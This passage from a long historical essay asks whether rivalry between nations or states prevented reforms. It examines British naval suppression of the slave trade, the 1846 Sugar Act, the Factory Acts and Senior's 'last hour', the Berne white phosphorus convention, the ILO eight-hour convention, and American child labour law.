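A slave trader who lost the protection of one flag could usually find another, which is a clear example of leakage. The United States had banned slave imports in 1808, but it did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from using its flag, and it refused to let British warships search American vessels. France agreed to searches in 1831, but the agreement was suspended in 1845 because of public anger over them. Even some British subjects continued the trade under foreign flags.

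Traders could also lose some ships and still make a profit. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, reported an axiom of the Customs House that no one can suppress an illegal trade whose profit exceeds 30 percent. The naval historian Christopher Lloyd estimated that the patrols stopped about 10 percent of the traffic. If a voyage cost £100 and brought in £130 when it succeeded, ten voyages would cost £1,000 and the nine that arrived would bring in £1,170. The navy would have had to stop nearly one ship in four to wipe out the profit, a larger share than the mixed courts ever dealt with, even on Martinez's highest estimate. Traders also took out insurance against capture and sent old, slow ships ahead as decoys.

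An average of 525,000 captives a decade crossed the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Kaufmann and Pape write that the trade continued "almost unabated", which is a little too strong, since slave ships had landed 771,000 people in the 1790s. But Britain had accounted for about half of that earlier total, so foreign ships must have landed around 370,000. Their trade then grew by roughly two-fifths. By this crude estimate, a good part of the trade Britain gave up moved to other countries' ships.

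By the late 1840s, slave exports from West Africa had risen again to more than 78,000 a year, close to the record of the 1780s, even though the patrols were at their largest.

### The Sugar Act of 1846

Parliament was partly to blame for this increase. Britain had long taxed foreign sugar far more heavily than sugar from its own colonies. By July 1846 the duties were 63 shillings a hundredweight (112 pounds) on foreign sugar and 14 on colonial sugar, so Britons ate almost no foreign sugar. But West Indian output had shrunk after the former slaves gained full freedom in 1838, and the price of sugar had reached a twenty-year high. The new prime minister, Lord John Russell, proposed to cut the foreign duty to 21 shillings immediately and then lower it in stages to the colonial rate. Slaves in Cuba and Brazil grew much of the sugar this would let in.

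Lord George Bentinck led the opposition in the House of Commons. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he admitted that slave-grown sugar would save the public "exactly one penny a pound", at least for a time. But he argued that free workers could not compete with slave labour. He cited a planter in Louisiana who got 1,500 tons of sugar a year from 300 slaves, and another in Mauritius who got 500 tons from 300 free labourers.

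Some supporters of the bill replied that other Europeans would buy the slave-grown sugar if Britain did not. Others thought that free labour would win in open competition and so discredit slavery. The bill passed by 265 votes to 135.

Absell (2025) tested these predictions in *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*. Absell collected monthly sugar prices in London and import volumes at Liverpool for ten producing countries from January 1840 to December 1853, then first estimated how much of a duty cut each producer kept by raising its price and how much it passed on to British buyers. To isolate the effect of the duties, Absell controlled for lasting differences between producers, shocks that hit all of them in a given month, and conditions specific to one producer in a given year.

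Foreign producers kept only about 10 percent of a duty cut, while colonial planters kept about 76 percent. Absell then worked out the gain to British consumers by multiplying three numbers: a supplier's share of spending on sugar, the fraction of the cut that it passed on, and the size of the cut. For foreign sugar this gives

0.24 × 0.91 × 1.58 ≈ 0.34

or 34 percent of what people had been consuming before. (The cut is a difference in logarithms, which is why it can be larger than 1.) Colonial sugar adds another 9 percent, for a total of 43. The total falls to 31 percent if the calculation leaves out sugar that merchants shipped on to the rest of Europe.

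Much of this gain depended on slavery. Cuba and Brazil, where slaves grew the sugar, accounted for 57 percent of it and for 95 percent of the reduction in the tariff's deadweight loss, the value that a tax destroys by preventing trades that both sides want. Before emancipation, merchants had re-exported all the foreign sugar that reached Britain. In 1846–52, foreign sugar made up about 15 percent of spending on the sugar that stayed in the country. Most of Britain's sugar still came from its colonies, but consumption had shifted towards sugar grown by slaves.

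Britain as a whole gained almost nothing in return, because losses in the West Indian trade offset the benefits elsewhere. Absell's estimates of the effect on national income range from a loss of 0.15 percentage points to a gain of 0.05. Russell had promised higher revenue from the duties, but revenue fell.

The Act's effect on the slave trade itself is harder to measure, and Absell has no direct evidence about production on the slave plantations. Landings of captives in the Brazilian provinces of Bahia and Pernambuco rose by 994 a year between 1840–45 and 1846–51, a small number compared with the 78,000 captives leaving West Africa each year. (Absell also gives a total increase of 12,780, which does not fit that rate.) Kaufmann and Pape nevertheless think the Act was the main reason for the rise in the late 1840s. They may be right, but European demand for sugar and coffee was already driving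 the Brazilian trade before 1846. Parliament was arguably paying for patrols against the trade while helping to make it more profitable.

### How the trade to Brazil and Cuba ended

Brazil outlawed the trade in 1831, as it had promised, but the law had no effect, and imports of enslaved people boomed later in the decade. Sullivan records in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* that in 1845 Britain's right to search Brazilian ships ran out and Brazil closed the mixed court at Rio. The foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, then relied on Brazil's earlier promise to treat slave trading as piracy, which any navy may suppress. An Act of that year authorised British warships to seize Brazilian slave ships and take them before British courts, though the government's lawyers later doubted that the Act was legal.

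Lord Palmerston, who succeeded Aberdeen, used the Act much more aggressively. A blockade at Buenos Aires ended in 1849, freeing warships for the Brazilian coast, where a well-placed informant told the British when slave ships were due. By June 1850 the navy was entering Brazilian harbours and burning ships there. At Paranaguá, a fort and a British warship exchanged fire.

On 8 July most of Brazil's deputies favoured strong resistance. Three days later the emperor and his Council of State decided to end the trade instead. They feared that a long conflict with Britain would paralyse commerce, cut the government's revenue and perhaps encourage the slaves to revolt. They also expected a war with Argentina and did not want Britain as an enemy at the same time. A new law followed in September. By the end of the year the trade had fallen steeply, and by 1853 it had almost disappeared.

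*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that British naval pressure succeeded partly because of conditions within Brazil, which some modern admirers of the campaign overlook. Brazil had been violent and unstable in the 1830s, and it did not have a government strong enough to enforce a ban on the slave trade along its own coast until the late 1840s. Many planters had also fallen into debt to the slave traders, most of whom were Portuguese, so the two groups no longer had quite the same interests. The historian Jeffrey Needell thinks that if the Liberals had been in office in 1850, the same British pressure would have led to resistance and chaos.

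This helps reconcile two judgements that seem to conflict. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of the Atlantic slave trade, while Eltis concluded, according to Lester, that naval suppression did very little. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships over the whole period but never came close to stopping the trade. Threatening the Brazilian state did far more, because Brazil could stop the landings and the British navy could not. In terms of the compliance condition, Britain spent decades trying to raise the chance of catching each trader, but its campaign succeeded when it put a large enough penalty on a government.

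Ending the slave trade to Cuba took longer because the United States gave it some protection. When British warships began searching for slavers in Cuban waters in 1858, the American reaction was so hostile that Britain feared the United States might seize the island, and it withdrew the ships. In 1862, during its Civil War, the United States agreed to mutual searches, so the American flag, which had been the most useful one for slavers, no longer protected them. Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867 under British pressure. The campaign depended on one dominant power acting largely alone, and opposition from other strong powers limited its pace.

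### Was slavery already in decline?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery mainly for economic reasons. As Shillington (2019) summarises the argument in *The Debate*, the Caribbean plantations were in serious decline by the last quarter of the eighteenth century, partly because they had lost markets through the American War of Independence. Meanwhile, industrial capitalists were replacing the merchants who had profited from the old protected trade. If Williams was right, Britain gave up a practice that was already failing, and its campaign proves little about whether societies can restrain competition.

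The figures for 1807 do not fit the decline thesis. World sugar production reached a new high in 1805, and Britain's share of it was growing. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked in 1803–07. Sugar output in the British colonies fell only after abolition. Kaufmann and Pape say that historians now regard the thesis as discredited, and they cite several, including Seymour Drescher, whose book on the subject is titled *Econocide*.

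A second economic explanation concerns the later campaign. Once Britain had given up the trade, it had a reason to deny slaves to its competitors too. West Indian planters supported the patrols for this reason, but by the late 1830s they had almost no political influence, and most other people in Britain stood to lose from higher sugar prices. The Sugar Act would also make no sense if the government's main aim had been to protect the colonies from slave-grown competition.

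### Religion, party politics and the votes in Parliament

Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign to a movement for religious and moral reform within Britain. Its core supporters were Dissenters (Protestants outside the established Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists). Many of them saw slavery as one part of a corrupt order that also included the aristocracy and the established Church, which discriminated against them. They also believed that God punished nations. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen argued that England was suffering war and the threat of revolution because God was angry, and that the sources of that anger lay in Africa and the West Indies.

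These beliefs explain why the abolitionists kept going when nobody followed them. Unlike the mill owners in the earlier example, who kept a safety rule only if their neighbours did, an abolitionist who feared divine punishment had reason to want Britain to stop trading in slaves whatever the French did. Foreign defiance seems, if anything, to have made the British more determined.

Committed abolitionists were always a minority. Around 1807 they had about thirty reliable votes in the House of Commons, roughly as many as the West Indian planters and merchants, so they had to offer other politicians something in return for support. In 1791–92, some 390,000 people had signed petitions against the trade, more than had voted for the Parliament that received them. Conservative leaders worried about their legitimacy, and abolition was a popular concession that did not change the political order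 at home. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite measures. The "saints", as people called the committed abolitionists, agreed on little except slavery and had no other votes to trade, so they could offer politicians only a share of the credit for abolition.

After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters, usually much more than the gap between the two main parties. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to cut the duty on foreign sugar. Abolitionists helped to bring down the government, which delayed the cut for five years.

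Other historians give more weight to events abroad. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, points out that the former slaves of Haiti had defeated Napoleon's attempt to restore slavery there, and that renewed war with France made Britain their ally in practice. He adds that British politicians expected Congress to end American slave imports in 1808 and did not want the United States to claim the moral credit first. These pressures help explain why abolition passed in 1807 after repeated failures, but they are less useful for explaining why Britain was still paying for patrols in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape's theory covers both dates, but they built it from this case alone and acknowledge that the case cannot show how widely the theory applies.

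The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied how members of Parliament voted on proposals to end the patrols. They found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main influence on support for the patrols, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a summary of their paper on Marginal Revolution.

The most important of these votes came in 1850, when a free trader named William Hutt proposed to end the African patrols and the treaties behind them. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* gives the result by party:

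| Party | To end the patrols | To continue |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Whigs | 48 | 176 |
| Peelites (free-trade Conservatives) | 17 | 23 |
| Protectionists | 89 | 33 |
| Total | 154 | 232 |

In 1850, nearly three-quarters of the Protectionists who voted wanted to stop policing the slave trade, although their ally Bentinck had warned in 1846 that cheap foreign sugar would encourage it. Perhaps they thought the Sugar Act had made the patrols pointless, or perhaps they had always cared more about the planters than the Africans. The Whigs, whose government had let the slave-grown sugar in, mostly voted to keep the patrols.

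However, Russell and Palmerston had threatened to resign if they lost the vote, so loyal Whigs had a reason to support the squadron whatever they thought of it. This makes it hard to separate conviction from party discipline. The vote was also close enough that if forty members had changed sides, the Commons would have voted to abandon the patrols only months before Brazil gave in.

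## Working hours and poisonous matches: labour rules between trading rivals

While Parliament argued over slave-grown sugar and African patrols, it was also deciding how long people could work in Britain's cotton mills. Opponents again warned that other countries would ignore the rule and take the trade. But the mill owners predicted a more sudden disaster than the planters had, the collapse of Britain's largest export industry.

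The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. It limited those under thirteen to eight hours a day and those under eighteen to twelve. It also provided for inspectors, since owners had largely ignored earlier Acts. Campaigners wanted a ten-hour limit for everyone under eighteen. Parliament was unwilling to limit adults' hours directly, but few mills could run without young workers, so this limit would in practice have shortened the day for adults too.

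Some employers wanted a law because they could not afford to shorten hours alone. In 1860, when Parliament was considering limits for bleaching works, one member said that Scottish bleachers were anxious to shorten their hours but couldn't unless the rest of the trade did the same (Hansard, *Bleaching and Dyeing Works Bill Committee*). This is the problem of the two mills, which Parliament could solve within Britain by binding both, but it had no authority over mills in Rouen or Massachusetts.

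### Senior's last hour

In *Letters on the Factory Act*, written during a tour of the Manchester district in 1837, Nassau Senior claimed to show that a cotton mill earned its whole net profit in the last hour of the working day. The claim mattered because Senior was an Oxford economist and the letters went to the president of the Board of Trade.

Suppose an owner invests £100,000, with £80,000 in the building and machinery and £20,000 in raw cotton and wages. At a gross profit of 15%, the mill sells £115,000 of goods a year. The law then allowed an average of 11½ hours a day, or 23 half-hours, so each half-hour of the working day brings in

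£115,000 ÷ 23 = £5,000 a year

According to Senior, the first twenty half-hours bring in £100,000, which just replaces the capital. The next half-hour brings in £5,000 to cover wear on the mill and machinery, and the last two provide the net profit of £10,000. By his calculation, the owner would lose all his profit if Parliament took away one hour, and would also be unable to pay for the wear if it took away an hour and a half.

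The mistake is to assume that a mill which stops an hour earlier still spends as much on cotton and wages. Marx pointed out in *Capital Volume One* that a mill working ten hours would use less cotton and wear out its machinery more slowly. The Spectator's earlier *Mr. Senior's Golden Tooth* (1844) objected instead that Senior charged the owner for an entire new mill every year. This seems to be a misreading, though an understandable one. Senior says that the £20,000 turns over in a little more than two months, so the owner spends it about five times a year, and the resulting £100,000 is the yearly bill for cotton and wages.

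With that in mind, the sum is easy to correct. Losing one hour cuts sales by two twenty-thirds, from £115,000 to £105,000. Cotton and wages fall by the same fraction, from £100,000 to about £91,300. Even if wear and tear stays at £5,000, the net profit is

£105,000 − £91,300 − £5,000 = £8,700

The owner loses 13% of the profit, not all of it. Wages fall in this calculation only if the mill pays by output rather than by the day, and Senior's letters describe factory hands as "almost all working by the piece". The workers would therefore have borne much of the loss, unless they produced more per hour.

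Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, checked the owners' claims against their private ledgers. They used the accounts of the Ashworth brothers, leading opponents of the ten-hour day, to calculate that cutting the working week from 69 hours to 60 would have reduced profit by 25.1%. The corrected version of Senior's example gives about 20% for the same cut. The owners' complaint therefore had a real basis, and if the Ashworths expected such a loss, they had reason to oppose the bill regardless of Senior's theory.

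The argument turned on fixed costs, which stay the same however much a mill produces. The higher they are, the more a shorter day hurts. Toms and Shepherd's figures show how far apart the estimates were:

| Source of the estimate | Fixed cost per pound of yarn, in pence |
|---|---|
| The Ashworths' calculation against the ten-hours bill | 3.887 |
| Toms and Shepherd's reworking of the Ashworths' ledgers | 1.856 |
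| Owners opposed to limits, average in 1833 | 1.516 |
| The factory inspector Leonard Horner, for two mills | 1.254 and 0.763 |
| Supporters of the ten-hour day, average in the 1840s | 0.297 |

Toms and Shepherd think the ledgers support the campaigners. But the reworked figure is about half what the Ashworths claimed and six times what the campaigners claimed, so neither claim was accurate. Robert Hyde Greg, another opponent, gave the official inquiry of 1833 one mill's accounts for a single bad year, when his family's other mills were earning more. He also described a charge for depreciation that does not appear in the mill's books.

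Unlike Greg, the mill owner and MP John Fielden led the campaign for a ten-hour working day. His mills already had a tradition of working ten hours, so a law would have imposed on his competitors a cost he was already paying.

### After the ten-hour limit

Parliament limited women and young people to ten hours of work a day in 1847, but many owners evaded the limit by employing them in relays. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, some kept the machinery going for fifteen hours, and an inspector would have had trouble proving how long any one person had worked. An Act of 1850 extended the day to ten and a half hours, but required women and young people to work it between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals. This made the limit easier to enforce, because an inspector who found a woman or young person at a machine at seven in the evening now had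 evidence of a breach.

Senior had expected Britain to lose its foreign markets first. Output would then shrink, which would raise costs further, until the English cotton industry became "mere matter of history". Nothing of the kind happened. Toms and Shepherd report an average return on capital of 6.6% for a sample of cotton firms in 1836–47 and 11.8% for another in 1849–60. Britain used 243 million pounds of cotton a year around 1830 and 1,022 million around 1860, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Yearbook of the Department of Agriculture* (1901). The number of mills in Lancashire grew by only 4% between 1839 and 1850, then by 19% in the next six years and by 33% in the six after that. (These are inspectors' figures, from a note in the text of *Capital* on the website Bibliomania.)

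Senior had predicted ruin, and a boom of this size refutes that. It doesn't prove that shorter hours made the mills richer, because trade was bad in the late 1830s and early 1840s and good in the 1850s. Profits might have been higher still without the law.

Some politicians changed their minds. Sir James Graham, who had fought the ten-hours bill in 1846, made what he called a "confession" to the Commons in 1860. He said that many of the predictions had proved false and that the law "had not materially injured the masters". John Roebuck, another former opponent, recalled the same year that he had heard about the last half-hour and "trembled for the manufacturers of England", as Hansard reports.

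Foreign mills probably failed to take the trade for two reasons. One is that people and machines could work faster. Horner had thought that no mill could produce as much in eleven hours as in twelve, but ten years later he admitted that he had underestimated both the workers and the machines, as Marx recounts in another passage on Bibliomania. Between the mid-1840s and about 1860, the yearly output of yarn per worker in British spinning mills rose by a third. Better machinery explains part of the rise, but Marx was surely right that workers also made up for the shorter day by working harder.

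The other reason is that Britain had a large cost advantage. John Cowell, who surveyed costs for the inquiry of 1833, found that spinning was considerably more expensive abroad, although foreign mills commonly ran for thirteen hours a day or more. Britain could therefore give up some of its advantage without waiting for other countries to agree. The advantage did not last. Tom Mann, a trade unionist, noted in 1891 that most British workers favoured a shorter day, but that most Lancashire cotton workers opposed one unless their foreign competitors cut their hours too. The owners had opposed shorter hours on the same grounds in 1837.

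### Phosphorus and the Berne Convention

The first successful treaty to deal with this fear concerned matches. White phosphorus made a cheap match that would strike on any rough surface, but its fumes gave some match workers a disease called phossy jaw. The poison seems to have entered through decayed teeth. Abscesses formed and the jawbone began to die. Surgeons often had to cut part of it out, and some patients died.

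Safety matches, which contain no white phosphorus, had been on sale for decades, but they light only on a coated strip. In 1898 two chemists working for the French state match monopoly, Henri Sévène and Émile Cahen, patented a match made with phosphorus sesquisulphide. It struck anywhere and did not cause the disease. From then on, a country that banned white phosphorus lost very little except the money it spent on changing over.

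In September 1906, diplomats at Berne agreed a convention that banned the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Hansard (1906) lists the seven countries that signed: France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Most of them had already given up white phosphorus or passed laws to do so. For these countries, the treaty was mainly a way to bring in the others.

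The main holdouts were countries that still made the matches. Japan, a large exporter, stayed out. A 1905 draft would have come into force only if Japan joined, but the governments that signed in 1906 dropped this condition, so Japan's absence did not block the convention. Britain's delegate refused to sign, but Parliament passed its own ban in 1908 and Britain then joined. Austria did not join until 1921, or Belgium until 1922, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, a Dutch government list of the parties. Countries that joined late had five years before the convention took effect for them, which gave their factories time to change over.

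Ten countries had ratified the treaty by the outbreak of war in 1914. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reports that thirteen more, including Japan, India and China, joined after an international labour conference recommended it in 1919. The ban on imports probably helped, because each new member closed another market to poisonous matches made outside the treaty and so reduced the advantage of staying out.

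### A tax in place of a ban

The United States never joined the convention, but it still got rid of poisonous matches. One obstacle was that the Diamond Match Company, the largest American producer, owned the American rights to the sesquisulphide patent, so a ban would have left its competitors dependent on it. In January 1911, under pressure from President Taft, the company gave up the patent so that anyone could use it.

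The other obstacle was the Constitution, which most lawyers thought did not allow Congress to ban a factory from making something within a single state. Congress could levy taxes, though, so *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) taxed the matches at two cents per hundred, enough to make them unsaleable. It also banned imports and exports of them, since Congress had clear power over foreign trade.

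The tax gave officials a simple way to check. Every packet had to carry a stamp. A manufacturer who made or sold the matches without one risked a fine of up to $1,000, up to two years in prison, or both, as *Internal revenue laws in force April 1, 1927* sets out, and forfeited the matches. The tax began on 1 July 1913 and raised practically no money, because American factories had stopped making white phosphorus matches. (Congress later tried a tax against child labour too, with a very different result.)

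### The eight-hour convention of 1919

The 1919 peace treaty created the International Labour Organization (ILO), which took the lesson of the two mills as a founding principle. The preamble to its constitution argues that a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions of labour stands in the way of others that want to improve their own. The ILO's first treaty, the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919*, applied this principle to working time. It limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week, with exceptions such as India, which could keep a 60-hour week.

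Britain never ratified the convention, although by 1919 most British industries already worked about 48 hours a week under agreements between employers and unions. Those agreements were looser on overtime than the convention, and the railways' arrangements in particular did not fit it. Ministers also worried that Britain would enforce the convention strictly while other countries signed it and interpreted it leniently. In 1926 the labour ministers of Britain, France, Germany, Belgium and Italy met in London and agreed on what the disputed clauses meant, but the British government still asked for a revision instead of ratifying. Labour governments in 1924 and 1929–31 were more willing to ratify, but fell before they could pass a bill.

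Other governments watched Britain. The Dutch legislature approved ratification, but the government meant to wait until it was certain that enough competing states would do the same, as Hansard (1924) explains. By 1930 nine countries had ratified fully and five conditionally. In 1938 there were eighteen full ratifications, and four states still had conditions, which Hansard (1938) gives in detail:

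| State | Who had to ratify before it would be bound |
|---|---|
| France | Germany and Britain |
| Italy | Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland |
| Austria | The main industrial states of Europe in the ILO, and neighbours with which it had economic relations |
| Latvia | Three states of chief industrial importance |

Conditional ratification is sensible because it lets a government promise to keep a rule without the risk of being the only one to do so. If everyone wants the same agreement, the promises should all take effect together. But it gives great power to the countries named most often in the conditions. Belgium had ratified without conditions. If Britain and Germany had done the same, the convention would have bound France, and Italy would have been waiting only for Switzerland. Neither did, so the French and Italian ratifications had still not taken effect in 1938.

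The eight-hour day itself spread much more widely than the treaty. According to Hansard's *International Labour Conventions*, France, Belgium, Germany, Switzerland, Sweden, Poland and many other countries passed eight-hour laws of some kind in the first years after the war. Fear of competition did not stop governments from passing these laws, but it seems to have made them reluctant to give up the right to change them. Germany used that right in December 1923, when it allowed many employers to go back to a ten-hour day.

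### Why matches were easier

The two treaties required very different changes. White phosphorus was one ingredient in one small industry, and after 1898 a substitute did the same job. The hours convention covered factories, mines and railways. The closest substitute for a lost hour of work was faster machinery and harder work, which took Lancashire years to achieve and which no government could be sure of in advance. In the compliance condition, G was close to zero for matches once the factories had changed over, but for hours it was uncertain, and every industry in the country could lobby about it.

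Breaches of the match rule were also much easier to detect. A chemist at a port can test a match for white phosphorus, so a member of the Berne Convention could enforce the rule on goods from any country, including those that had never signed. A bolt of cloth looks the same whether the weaver worked eight hours or twelve. To check compliance with the hours convention, France would have needed to know how long people worked in German factories, and it had no inspectors there.

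This makes matches a weak counterexample to the inevitability claim, because people gave up a dangerous practice once it was barely worth keeping. The hours convention is better evidence for the argument from competition, since several governments openly said they were waiting for their rivals. But nobody showed that a country that kept to 48 hours would have suffered much, and Britain had prospered after shortening its hours alone in 1847. Governments may have overestimated the risk of acting alone.

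### Do countries undercut each other now?

Modern studies suggest that competition between countries does weaken labour standards to some extent, though it depends on the standard. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) compared workers' rights to organise and bargain in many countries between 1985 and 2002. When these rights weakened elsewhere, a country's own tended to weaken too. The effect was clearer in how governments enforced the law than in the law itself. We would expect this if governments wanted to compete without being seen to, because lax enforcement attracts less attention than repealing a law. The same pattern could also pull standards up if enough countries began to raise theirs.

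Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom?*, studied rules that protect employees from dismissal in mostly rich countries. Countries that relaxed these rules attracted more investment by American multinationals, and Olney found evidence that governments were undercutting each other. This is probably the most direct support for the race to the bottom, but it concerns the cost of firing people, which matters a great deal to a company deciding where to build. The finding may not extend to bans on poisons or child labour.

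Mosley and Uno (2007), in *Racing to the Bottom or Climbing to the Top?*, found that developing countries with more foreign direct investment tended to have better labour rights, while those more open to trade tended to have worse ones. A multinational that owns a factory may bring its own practices and has a reputation to protect, whereas a local supplier competing for orders on price has less room to treat workers generously. But these are correlations, and investors may have preferred countries that already treated workers well.

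An experiment in Bangladesh avoids that problem, at least for one rule. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with a group of foreign clothing companies and 84 of their supplier factories. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many of the committees barely functioned. The companies began enforcing the law at about half of the factories, chosen at random. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, with no sign that the factories cut jobs or wages or became less productive. Like Senior's mill owners, the suppliers had less to lose from the rule than feared. But they complied because important customers were checking, and no such customers were checking working hours in France or Germany in the 1920s.

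## Child labour in the United States: rival states under one government

American states competed for industry much as the countries at Berne did. Although they had a single legislature above them, which should have made child labour fairly easy to restrain, Congress took twenty-five years, from 1916 to 1941, to establish a national minimum age that the Supreme Court would accept. By then most working children had already left the workforce.

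The census of 1900 counted about 1.75 million workers aged 10 to 15, or roughly 18% of children that age. Most of them worked on farms, which few of the early laws covered. Reformers concentrated on mines and factories, especially cotton mills.

### Why states waited for each other

By 1910, 43 states had limited the ages or working hours of children in manufacturing, and by 1915 the most common minimum age was 14. North Carolina, a major cotton state, still let children start at 12. Many states, particularly in the South, resisted reform, according to *History of child labor in the United States* (Schuman, 2017). Opponents often denied there was a problem or said work was good for children. By the early 1900s many reformers had given up on getting uniform laws state by state and wanted a federal law.

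In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), federal lawyers told the U.S. Supreme Court that whenever a state considered a stricter law, its manufacturers objected that they could not compete with those in a neighbouring state that had no such law. The lawyers said states had repealed good laws and postponed others for this reason alone. They doubted that child labour was really cheaper, but argued that manufacturers' belief that it was cheaper was enough to change where an industry grew and had plainly influenced legislatures.

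Members of the Berne Convention could protect themselves by refusing poisonous matches at the border. The lawyers thought a state might be allowed to refuse child-made goods from other states, but that this would not help enough. A Massachusetts mill also sold cloth in New York and overseas, where a Massachusetts ban could not keep out Carolina cloth.

### Two federal laws and two defeats

In the Keating–Owen Act of September 1916, Congress used its power over trade between states to restrict child labour without forbidding employers to hire children. A mine could not ship its products to another state or abroad if children under 16 had worked there in the previous thirty days. The same rule applied to factories where children under 14 had worked, or where children of 14 and 15 had worked more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week, or between seven in the evening and six in the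 morning.

Under the thirty-day rule, the ban covered everything the factory produced, whether or not a child had touched it, so an inspector only had to find a child at work there. The rule thus avoided the detection problem that later arose under the hours convention.

A father in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued on behalf of his two young sons, who worked in a cotton mill. In June 1918 the Court ruled for him by five votes to four and struck down the Act. Justice William Day, writing for the majority, accepted that a state with strict laws might be at a disadvantage. But he argued that many local laws and conditions give one state an advantage over another, and that the Constitution gave Congress no general authority to even out such differences. As an example, he said that some states had minimum wages for women, but Congress could not shut out goods from the states that had none. Day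 also distinguished cloth, which was harmless in itself, from the lottery tickets and impure food that the Court had allowed Congress to ban.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied for the minority that Congress had unqualified power over trade between states, whatever the effect on their internal policies. He pointed out that without a Constitution, a state's ability to sell across its border would depend on its neighbours. This seems right, and it makes the majority's position awkward. France could put a tariff on German cloth, but Massachusetts had given up the right to tax Carolina cloth by joining the Union. If Congress could not act either, an American state had less protection from a rival's low standards than an independent country did.

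Congress next tried a tax, as it had with white phosphorus matches. From 1919, a mine or factory that knowingly broke the same age and hour limits owed a tenth of its net profit for the year. The Supreme Court struck this down too, in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), and this time Holmes voted with the majority. Chief Justice William Howard Taft concluded that the charge was a penalty rather than a tax, because it was the same whether a firm employed one child for a day or 500 for a year, and a firm that did not know a child was under age owed nothing. The match tax had been charged on each hundred matches, like an ordinary duty on goods.

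### The amendment that failed and the law that lasted

In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would let it regulate the labour of anyone under 18. The amendment needed 36 of the 48 states to ratify it, but only 28 had done so by 1937, and it never took effect.

Fear of competition is a poor explanation for this failure. No state would have been bound until 36 had agreed, and then the same federal law could have covered all of them, so a state risked nothing by ratifying ahead of its rivals. France was in the same position when it conditionally ratified the hours convention. Some of the states that refused probably wanted to keep an advantage they had, or thought they had. Many opponents objected to federal power over the family. Hammond and Hershkoff (2026), in *Child Labor and State Constitutionalism*, note that employers in the 1920s portrayed regulation as intrusive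 and even socialist, and that similar arguments have returned.

The Depression changed employers' calculations because plenty of adults now needed work. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, each industry drew up a code of fair competition that the federal government could enforce. The cotton textile industry adopted the first code, which set a minimum age of 16, and most other industries followed. The codes bound mills in every state at once but lasted less than two years, because the Supreme Court struck down the Act in 1935.

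Congress returned to the method of the 1916 Keating–Owen Act in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which barred shipments from any workplace that had broken its child labour rules in the previous thirty days. The 1938 act set a basic minimum age of 16, or 18 for hazardous jobs, and let children of 14 and 15 do some kinds of work outside school hours.

The test case concerned adults' wages and hours at a lumber business in Georgia, but it settled the issue for children too. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act and overruled *Hammer*. The Court accepted that Congress could legitimately try to stop trade between states from being used to spread bad labour conditions, a purpose the 1918 majority had rejected. It added that even a small amount of cheap production can affect a whole industry, so Congress did not have to exempt small firms (opinion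 abridged by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013).

The economics of the argument had hardly changed since 1918, but the Court had changed, and Gillman and colleagues observe that no conservative remained on it to dissent. The delay therefore had less to do with competitive pressure too strong for Congress to resist than with a dispute over its legal authority to act.

### Did the laws reduce child labour?

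Child labour had fallen sharply before 1938. According to census figures, about 16% of children aged 10 to 13 were working in 1880, and only about 3% in 1930. Among those aged 14 and 15, the share fell from about 37% to 11%. Some of this decline happened while states had age limits but the federal government did not, so economists have asked whether the state laws caused it.

Carolyn Moehling, an economic historian, tested this in 1999 with census records from 1880, 1900 and 1910. Child labour was falling nearly everywhere, so a decline after a state passed a law would not show that the law had caused it. Moehling therefore measured how the gap in employment between 13-year-olds, whom a minimum age of 14 barred from factory work, and 14-year-olds, who were still allowed to do it, changed after states adopted that limit. She then compared this with the change in states without the limit.

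Some invented numbers show how this works. They give the change, in percentage points, in the share of children with a job:

| | 13-year-olds | 14-year-olds | Extra change among 13-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that adopted a minimum age of 14 | −8 | −6 | −2 |
| States that did not | −6 | −4.5 | −1.5 |

Work among 13-year-olds fell by eight points where the law applied, which looks impressive. But most of that fall also happened among 14-year-olds in the same states, and 13-year-olds were leaving work slightly faster than 14-year-olds even without a law. The estimated effect of the law is only

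−2 − (−1.5) = −0.5 points

Moehling similarly estimated that minimum age laws had relatively little effect on children's occupations and contributed little to the long decline in child labour.

The fall in child labour has other possible explanations. Wages rose, so fewer families needed a child's earnings. New machinery took over some of the jobs children did, and immigration gave employers more unskilled adults to hire. Most of the fall was in farming, where factory laws can have had little effect.

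However, the method could miss part of a law's effect. If a mill stopped hiring anyone who looked too young, some 14-year-olds would also have lost their jobs, and their job losses would look like part of the general trend in the comparison. Enforcement was also poor in the early years. Parents and employers lied to inspectors about children's ages, and Florence Kelley, an energetic factory inspector in Illinois, reported in 1895 that she could not stop illegal child labour from increasing. The weak result for these barely enforced laws therefore does not show that a well-enforced law would fail.

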